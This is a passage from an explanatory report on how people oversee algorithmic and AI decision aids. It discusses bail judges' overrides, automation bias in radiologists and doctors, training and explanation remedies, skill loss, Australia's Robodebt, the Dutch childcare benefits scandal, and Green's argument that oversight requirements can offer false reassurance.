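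Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, examined who benefited from the default, which was the same for all defendants with the same score. Judges were more likely to depart from it for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar moderate-risk white defendants. Judges in areas with larger white populations also followed the new default more often, which widened the racial gap across the state.

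Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with similar cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations made judges more lenient, apparently because a judge who follows one can share the blame if things go wrong. The caseworker gets the same protection by agreeing with her software, though in the cases Albright studied it helped defendants get out of jail.

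### Bail judges against the algorithm

None of the Kentucky studies directly measures whether an individual judge's overrides were good ones, because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. So when a judge overrides a recommendation to release someone, nobody can check whether she was mistaken.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around this problem by studying a large American city where courts assign bail cases to judges more or less at random. The defendants a strict judge detains therefore resemble some of those a lenient judge releases, so the researchers could use the lenient judge's cases to estimate what the detained defendants would have done if released. They could then compare each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants.

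They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than they would have by overriding at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and they reacted less strongly to striking events.

The comparison evaluates judges by one outcome, misconduct before trial. If a judge released a single parent despite a high risk score because of what jail would do to the children, that would count as a poor override even if she knowingly accepted the risk. Such decisions may account for some of the 90%, but they are unlikely to explain the judges whose choices were no better than random.

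### Why some overrides help and others do harm

The Pittsburgh and bail results are compatible because noticing that a score rests on a data error is a different skill from predicting behaviour better than a sound model does. The hotline staff had the caller's account and their own view of the records, which could help them spot such errors. A bail judge who sees much the same facts as the algorithm but gives more weight to a shocking charge is likely to make the prediction worse.

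Overrides are therefore most likely to improve a decision when the reviewer knows something specific that the system does not, such as that a record is out of date or that the questionnaire has no box for homelessness. They are least likely to help when she has the same information as the system but a different feeling about it, which is also when stereotypes can influence her most. This distinction is not a perfect guide, since the hotline workers narrowed a racial gap using broad impressions of a family.

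The consequences a reviewer faces for a mistake also matter. Polish counsellors rarely disagreed with the algorithm because they risked trouble by doing so, while Kentucky judges disagreed with lenient advice because they risked trouble by releasing people. In both places, these personal risks could lead reviewers to decide on grounds other than the merits of the case.

Feedback would help, but the people who most need it may never get it. A caseworker who wrongly pays a claim may hear about it when an auditor finds the overpayment. If she wrongly lets a refusal stand and the claimant gives up, she will go on thinking she was right.

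### Free, justified and restricted overrides

An organisation has roughly three options:

| Policy | What an override requires | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | No more than agreeing does | Reviewers act on doubts that fall short of certainty | Haste and prejudice get through as well |
| Justified | A written reason | Other people can check the reasoning | Reviewers let doubtful outputs stand or adjust the inputs |
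| Restricted | Approval, or permission in one direction only | Blocks the more harmful kind of override | Leaves errors in the other direction in place |

Free overrides suit decisions that are easy to reverse and reviewers who have good information of their own. They would be a poor choice for judges like most of those in the bail study, which supports the case for tighter limits on discretion.

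Restrictions on overrides work best where one mistake is clearly worse than the other. Spain let officers add protection but not remove it. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval before staff could override the highest scores, and staff still resisted many of the faulty ones. An approval step therefore need not stop good overrides if supervisors are willing to listen. In Poland, managers who had never examined the case could block a change to avoid attention. A benefits agency could let any caseworker overturn a refusal but require a second opinion before anyone refused a claim that the software would have approved.

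Requiring reviewers to justify overrides is a sensible middle course, provided that they must also give a reason when they agree. If an agency's reviewers spent one minute explaining each decision on 11,400 flagged claims a year, this would take only 190 hours, or about 6% of the working time of two full-time reviewers. Some reviewers would paste in the same sentence each time, so the agency would have to read a sample of the explanations.

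Although a tenth of the judges did so well, most organisations would struggle to identify their best reviewers in order to give them more freedom. A caseworker who makes 50 overrides a year and is right 60% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere between 46% and 74% in a particular year, and the agency would first have to establish the right answer in every case. Grouping overrides by reason would be easier. If overrides based on outdated income records nearly always proved right and those based on a claimant's manner did not, the agency could let staff make the first kind freely, require approval for the second, and correct the income data.

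## Training, workload and the limits of attention

A reviewer with the time and freedom to override the system can still approve a wrong output because she does not notice the error. Psychologists who study automation distinguish two such mistakes. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output. For example, a caseworker refuses a claim because the software flagged it, although a payslip in the file shows that the claimant is entitled to the money. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when she pays a claim that rests on a forged payslip.

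### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Attention fades when there is little to find. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like dial for two hours and report when its hand occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour. In a review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) notes that vigilance also declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads.

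A light caseload can be tedious too. Faas and colleagues spent three months following eight university tutors who had to comment on at least five of a learning assistant's conversations a week. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not see whether their comments changed anything. Towards the end, the researchers gave them a redesigned screen with a filter for choosing which conversations to read. The filter made the work more stimulating, but the tutors still doubted that the work mattered. The study was about how the work felt, not how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught.

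Reviewers are also likely to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, partly because they then have less reason to investigate a suspicion. Suppose a reviewer notices something odd in 80% of the wrong outputs she reads and in 10% of the correct ones. If 30% of all outputs are wrong, an odd-looking output is wrong 77% of the time, and she should investigate it. If only 1% are wrong, an odd-looking output is wrong just 7% of the time. For the same reason, most fraud flags are false when fraud is rare. A busy reviewer whose suspicions are usually wrong will stop following them up, and errors that looked odd to her will go through.

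A reviewer gets little practice at catching errors when the system is usually right. If she reads 25 outputs a day and 1% are wrong, she sees one error every four working days. If she catches one error in five, she corrects one about every 20 working days, and may conclude that the system hardly ever fails. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as the system becomes more accurate.

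### Radiologists reading mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether wrong advice could mislead specialists. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

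| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Correct ratings over all 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The overall figures are averages of the other two columns, weighted by the 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. On average, inexperienced radiologists correctly rated only two or three of the 12 images with wrong suggestions, while very experienced ones correctly rated five or six. The inexperienced group was also the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was, which in a clinic could lead to needless tests.

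The experiment cannot show how often this happens in practice. No patient depended on the ratings, and Sánchez points out that systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. Diagnostic Imaging adds that the researchers did not compare these results with the radiologists' performance without AI. If the 12 images were harder than the other 28, some of the gap would have appeared even without AI.

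An eye-tracking experiment described by Sánchez tested errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Among cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the median reader found 71% unaided but only 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also spent less time looking at these cases. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing was there. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

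Despite these errors, AI can improve breast screening overall. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group. Readers may have missed some cancers because the AI did not mark them, but if so, the AI helped them find more than it caused them to miss.

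### Risk scores and stereotypes

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, studied how people use a risk score. They paid 554 online participants to estimate how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested if released before trial, and participants earned more for more accurate predictions. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants, and a randomly chosen group also saw a score from a statistical model. All the defendants had been released, so the researchers knew whether they had missed court or been arrested.

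To measure how far the score moved people's predictions about a defendant, Green and Chen used this formula:

influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here c is the average prediction of participants who did not see the score, t is the average prediction of those who did, and r is the score. If the average prediction is a 40% risk without the score and 50% after seeing a score of 60%, the score's influence is 0.5, because the average moved halfway towards it.

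Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the model did alone, and more confident participants tended to do worse. When the score was higher than participants' own estimates, it raised their predictions 25.9% more for Black defendants than for white defendants. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the score did when the defendant was Black. The model did not use race as an input, so this bias came from the participants. Green and Chen acknowledge that judges might behave differently from online participants.

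Green and Chen's second paper that year, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, compared several ways of presenting the score. Some improved people's predictions, but under all of them participants misjudged their own accuracy and the model's, failed to rely on the model more when it performed better, and showed bias in how they used it. Green and Chen (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that a risk score may also make people care more about reducing risk and less about other aims, such as a defendant's liberty, so more accurate predictions need not lead to better decisions.

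Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) use "selective adherence" to mean following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. In two experiments in the Netherlands, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They followed it no more often when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. In the second experiment, however, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from a person or an algorithm again made no significant difference.

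The researchers then repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, who did not show this pattern. The Netherlands had just been through a scandal over an algorithm that helped officials wrongly accuse parents of childcare benefit fraud. The researchers suspect the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, awareness can help, though the experiment cannot show how long the effect lasts.

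Sánchez describes a similar result in medicine, where the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Warning reviewers about machines' weaknesses may therefore miss part of the problem, which is that people struggle to judge advice when they are unsure themselves.

### Professionals and a discriminatory system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a system that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay, then trained AI models on the results. Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each made 12 choices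 between pairs of these people, as if hiring or lending. Part of the professionals' pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had done.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" system that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. Their screen also showed a separate grade for each characteristic, so they could see when an applicant lost marks for being a woman.

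Professionals who used the generic system followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair system favoured neither sex, and those with the generic system favoured men. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, and the fair system did not remove the nationality bias.

Yet most of the professionals did not always follow either system's advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms, rather than automation bias. But advice that people often ignore can still shift their choices on average, and in this experiment it turned a preference for women into a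 preference for men. An organisation's reviewers could therefore frequently disagree with a biased system and still make biased decisions.

Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

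### General training and practice on errors

Many organisations respond to automation bias with training, which European law also requires for some reviewers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan involving 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate the models' answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from one such model, ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

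Doctors who saw the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those who saw the altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This is an average over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases with altered recommendations, scores on those were about 28 points lower.

Twenty hours of training therefore did not make these doctors immune to bad advice. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have helped, and untrained doctors might have lost even more.

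Practice on known errors is a more specific kind of training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the aid's failures during training checked its later advice more thoroughly. The radiologists in the mammography experiment, by contrast, began with ten correct suggestions in a row.

A laboratory experiment cannot show whether people keep checking after months of mostly correct advice. If the effect wears off, an organisation would have to repeat the practice, perhaps by placing known wrong outputs among real cases. This would also measure how many errors reviewers catch and give them some of the feedback that Gaudeul and colleagues' participants lacked. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly proposes giving decision-makers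 data on their own performance and possible biases.

### Warnings and explanations

A warning about a particular case can help a reviewer see where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in the use of AI assessed six cases with help from ChatGPT-5.1. Its recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic-light signal and numerical rating for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other.

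Both groups had AI training, so the difference came from the extra information. The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. The light also depended on ratings by three other language models. If those models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light would make the wrong answer more convincing. Six cases are also too few to show whether doctors would still pay attention to the light after hundreds of cases or would start to ignore it, as hospital staff ignore frequent alerts.

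Another common remedy is to show reviewers an explanation of the system's reasoning in the hope that they will spot its flaws, but results are mixed. In one experiment with radiology cases, doctors who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning diagnosed 12.2% more accurately than doctors without AI, and 7.2% more accurately than those who saw only the model's answer. Digital Health Insights describes another experiment in which a plain AI prediction improved accuracy by 25.8% and a prediction with an explanation by 17.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations helped physicians judge when to be confident in their own answers.

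*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, finds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. One possible reason, according to Sánchez, is that many explanations are approximations that software produces after the prediction, so they can be persuasive without showing how the system reached its answer. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the explanation did show that gender affected the grade, but professionals still followed the advice as readily as they followed the fair system's.

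Explanations probably help most when they point to something the reviewer can check. According to the same review, people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. A radiologist can quickly look at the part of an image that the software has marked, but verifying a whole diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one without help. In a benefits office, the explanation "income record dated March 2024" is more useful than "income was an important factor", because the caseworker can ask the claimant for a newer payslip.

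### Deciding first, more time and accountability

A randomised trial with 70 clinicians tested whether it helps to judge a case before seeing the system's output. One group received the AI's diagnosis before making their own, while the other made their own diagnosis first. In both groups, the AI also summarised where the two diagnoses agreed and differed. Clinicians were 85% accurate when they received the AI's diagnosis first and 82% when they made their own first, compared with 75% when they used only conventional resources.

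Deciding before seeing the AI's advice did not improve accuracy in this trial. But the advice was generally good, and an independent first judgement should be most useful when the advice is wrong. A trial that compared the two orders and deliberately included some wrong advice would be a better test.

More time helps only if reviewers had too little before and use the extra time to examine the evidence. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check AI marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The Pakistani doctors had 75 minutes for six cases, or 12.5 minutes each, and still followed bad advice. Neither study compared shorter and longer reviews, so they do not show how much extra time improves oversight.

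Personal accountability might also make reviewers more careful. Dratsch recommended it in an interview with RSNA, a radiologists' association, but the mammography experiment did not test it. In a flight-simulation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

Accountability can backfire if an agency blames caseworkers only when they wrongly override the system. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study felt answerable mainly to their employers, which could make them less willing to challenge a biased system their employers had chosen.

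Nearly all this evidence comes from a single session or a few dozen cases. The three-month study of tutors is an exception, but it did not measure accuracy. An organisation that adopts one of these remedies should therefore measure the remedy's effect again after several months, when the novelty has worn off.

### When a person makes the system less accurate

Reviewers may introduce more errors than they catch. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

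People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to reduce performance. The losses were mainly in tasks where people made decisions, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

A short calculation shows why a good system is hard to improve. Let a be the share of the system's outputs that are right, d the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right outputs that she changes to wrong ones. Then:

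accuracy together = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

Human review makes decisions more accurate than the system alone only if d / f is greater than a / (1 − a), where a is the system's accuracy, d is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of its right answers that she changes to wrong ones. If the system is right 90% of the time, d has to be more than nine times f, and if it is right 99% of the time, more than 99 times f.

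In the mammography experiment, the system's suggestions were right for 28 of 40 images (70%). The very experienced radiologists were right 71% of the time and the inexperienced ones 62%. If the system had been right 90% of the time and the very experienced radiologists had responded to its suggestions in the same way, they would have reduced its accuracy to 79%. This is only an illustration, because they might have trusted a better system more, and a slightly different rating does not always affect the patient's care.

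Later experiments with language models had similar results. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers did not test why, but doctors may have rejected correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression. In the trial with 70 clinicians, those who used software designed for collaboration did about as well as the AI alone. Better design may therefore close the gap between assisted clinicians and the AI, though the clinicians still did not measurably improve on the AI's accuracy.

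In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article on the psychology of oversight, reaches a similar conclusion from research up to 2025. People struggle to tell right outputs from wrong ones, especially as systems improve, and human-AI teams rarely outperform the AI alone. The article also notes that people affected by AI decisions tend to feel more comfortable when a human is involved. A hospital or benefits office could therefore gain public trust by adding a reviewer who makes its decisions no better, or even slightly worse.

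These comparisons may underestimate what a reviewer can contribute in real work. In an experiment with written cases, the model is given all the information the doctor has, but a caseworker can phone the claimant and learn something that was never in the data.

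## How organisations come to rely on the system

A new decision-support system usually runs alongside the old way of working at first, so experienced staff can compare its output with their own judgement. Over the years, the organisation may arrange its budget, staffing and targets around that output. A reviewer who doubts a score is then questioning her employer's plans as well as the software.

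### How reliance grows

Reliance often begins with staffing. Managers expect the software to save time, so they cut posts or leave them vacant. If the software later proves unreliable, the organisation no longer has enough people to do the work without it. Claims would pile up while it hired and trained new staff, so managers have a strong reason to keep using a system they know is faulty.

The remaining staff get less practice. A caseworker who used to work out entitlements from payslips now confirms a figure on a screen, and new recruits may never learn the calculation. Both are then less likely to notice a wrong figure.

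Managers may also set targets from the system's output. At the lenient threshold, the invented benefits agency's system flags 11,400 claims, 1,600 of them correctly. If the finance department expects 3,000 flags to lead to recovered money and makes that a staff target, reviewers can reach it only by confirming at least 1,400 false flags, and a careful reviewer will seem to be underperforming.

Other offices receive the result without the reviewer's doubts. She may have confirmed a flag because she had no evidence either way, but the debt collection office sees only an unpaid debt, and whoever handles the person's next claim sees a history of overpayment. If developers retrain the model on past outcomes, the case will also count as an example of a wrong claim.

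By this point, disagreeing with the system looks like a mistake. A manager who notices that one caseworker clears far more flags than her colleagues may send her for retraining, even if she is the only one of them who reads the payslips.

An organisation can come to rely on a system without anyone deciding to abandon oversight. This reliance is not always a mistake, since few benefits offices would do better working by hand. It becomes dangerous when nobody in the organisation can still tell whether the system is right, or when the people who can tell lack the power to stop it.

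### Whether skills fade

Researchers have measured loss of skill in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports that in a 2025 Polish study, this share fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in examinations without AI after doctors began using AI routinely.

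The study compared results before and after AI was introduced, so something else may also have changed, such as the mix of patients or the pressure of work. Sánchez treats this kind of evidence as a reason for further research, not as proof.

A separate Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 mm across.

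| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the only statistically significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI. Their improvement did not last once they no longer had it, but neither group ended up significantly worse than it began.

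The Norwegian results also make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely among these doctors. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell to about 0.73 times their earlier level. In the Norwegian study, the 95% confidence intervals for the equivalent figure start at 0.76 for experienced doctors and 0.79 for inexperienced ones. The comparison is rough because the studies counted different growths.

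However, the Norwegian doctors had not used AI for long. The experienced ones averaged about 180 examinations with it, and three of the inexperienced ones did 25 or fewer examinations after losing access to it. Years of use might have a different effect, as might learning the job with AI from the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better, but the study included only six doctors.

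Loss of skill is a reasonable worry, but the evidence is not yet conclusive. An organisation can test its own staff. Every few months, a benefits office could give caseworkers some claims without the system's score and check whether their accuracy was falling.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover suspected overpayments of welfare benefits. The department had long compared the earnings that people reported with what their employers told the tax office. Before Robodebt, a mismatch only started an inquiry. Each year, compliance officers took about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the person concerned and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) notes that a human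 took part in every investigation.

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later examined the scheme. Its overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes how the department came to treat the tax data as enough to establish a debt unless the person disproved it. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

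The debts came from income averaging. Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the software spread the total pay an employer reported evenly over the period the employer gave, often a whole year. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging assigns her A$500 of income in every fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total, and adds a 10% penalty, although she owes nothing. Michigan's unemployment agency made the same mistake with quarterly wages.

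The package of measures that included Robodebt was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and those savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters so that people would respond online, and it told compliance officers to direct people to the website. The Commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in the main automated phase, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023).

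Recipients now had to do the checking. They had to account for earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some letters went to old addresses. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people had made contact, so the department had reason to expect that most would not reply. If people didn't reply, the software averaged their income. It also averaged the income of people who logged on and confirmed that their annual total was right, without warning them that it would. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the automated phase.

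Evidence from inside the department matches several of the steps by which reliance grows. Karen Harfield, a senior manager, knew by about September 2016 that averaging was affecting more people than intended. She told the Commission that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the government's budget targets required more interventions, according to The New Daily's *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (2022). A former employee testified that staff had no training to review averaged debts and that whenever they raised concerns, managers replied that the system was "working as intended" (The QLDR, *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*). A later conduct inquiry found that people often saw criticism as holding up government policy, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants ‘lost their way’ and broke rules* (2024).

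The department did not even save the staff time it had hoped to save. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary workers to deal with enquiries.

### The warnings and the cost

The department had early notice that averaging was probably unlawful. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that it might conflict with the law. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month didn't mention averaging and said no legislation was needed.

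The Ombudsman investigated in early 2017, after newspapers reported debts that were demonstrably wrong. The Department of Social Services supplied new internal advice that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no law. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 document with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman relied on this misleading information and accepted in an April report that the scheme's rules reflected the law. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

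Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to benefit decisions, set aside some debts because averaging income could not prove that the money was owed. The Department of Human Services corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. In August 2018 an outside law firm wrote in a draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it. The government conceded this only in November 2019, after two people had gone to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General had advised that averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

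Lawyers, frontline staff and tribunal members had all noticed the error. None of them had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power over the scheme, although the tribunal had it over individual debts.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) reported in July of that year that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". Its recommendations included better ways for frontline staff to give feedback and a body with the power to audit automated decisions. It also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. That agency's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concludes that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The agency found no corrupt conduct by the other four, and it referred nobody for prosecution because it did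 not have enough admissible evidence. Robodebt thus involved concealment as well as reliance on the system, and an honest organisation might have stopped much sooner.

The latest figures on Robodebt come from the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It later repaid the money and agreed to a A$112 million settlement, which the court approved in 2021. Documents from the Royal Commission then led to a second settlement, approved on 23 June 2026, under which the government will pay up to A$548.5 million more. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation, including A$35 million for the company that funded the litigation, and the rest is for legal and administrative costs.

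People can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 if the government took more from them than they owed. Others can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them loss. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may lead to a much larger payment. The court expects the fixed payments to be made by February 2027 and the rest by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

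### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of being inaccurate, and officials manually reviewed those with high scores. The officials did not learn why the model had given a high score, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the scandal brought down the government. Most of the parents had low incomes, and a disproportionate number came from ethnic minorities.

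An official who is told that a file is suspicious, but not why, can search all of it until something turns up or assume that the model has found something she cannot see. A long enough search of a family's paperwork may well turn up a missing form or a small discrepancy, which seems to confirm the model's score. Without the reason, she cannot object if the applicant's nationality raised the score.

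Employees at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions don't know when a model has flagged a case they receive, so they have less reason to assume that something is wrong with it. An organisation can defend either hiding the flag or showing it with reasons that the official can check. Telling the official only that the person is under suspicion is probably worse than either.

The model selected families for examination, but officials decided that those families had committed fraud. Better information about the score would not by itself have made the officials fair.

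### The moral crumple zone

When such a system causes harm, the blame may fall on the nearest human, whom Crootof and colleagues call a "liability sponge". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, a person who had little real control over the system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people responsible for it.

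Green gives an example from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" work. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, investigators must reject 24 of every 25 matches to avoid pursuing innocent people.

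Green agrees that the investigators could have been more thorough but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to use the software. Both judgements can be right. A detective who knows how often the matches are wrong should look for other evidence before making an arrest, but punishing him doesn't make the software more accurate, so his successor would still face the same 24 false matches.

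Robodebt had few reviewers to blame, so the department blamed the recipients. In 2018 it told the Ombudsman that averaging was justified partly because it used the method only when people had not taken the opportunity to provide information. According to InDaily, some senior officials in the department delegated unsustainable amounts of work to junior staff and deflected accountability for it.

### Green's case against oversight policies

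Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. If people cannot reliably correct an algorithm, as research suggests, the requirement gives little protection. It still reassures politicians and the public, so governments adopt systems they might otherwise have rejected. It also gives them someone to blame when a system fails. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

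Green also rejects frequent overrides as a remedy. If an agency distrusts an algorithm enough to want staff to overrule it regularly, the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Even perfect reviewers would not solve the whole problem, because some uses are unjust however accurate the software is, and good reviewers would make those uses harder to oppose.

The claim about reassurance is the hardest to prove, since nobody can observe what a government would have done without the promise of a reviewer. Robodebt counts somewhat against it, because the government went ahead with a scheme designed to exclude humans. The child-welfare screeners in Pittsburgh also show that some reviewers resist faulty scores. Green's argument is strongest where an agency answers criticism of a system by pointing to its reviewers but has never tested whether they catch errors.

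Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to explain in writing why the use is acceptable at all, how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. The last two answers determine who should decide:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people | Only people |
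| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people |

Where the table entry is "mainly or only people", the algorithm may contribute only if rigorous research shows that it helps. If the agency plans to rely on reviewers, it must also show that they can do the job by running experiments, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who will use the system. It would keep monitoring the reviewers afterwards.

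The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report before the agency could use the algorithm. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report on any new surveillance technology and get the city council's approval after a public meeting.

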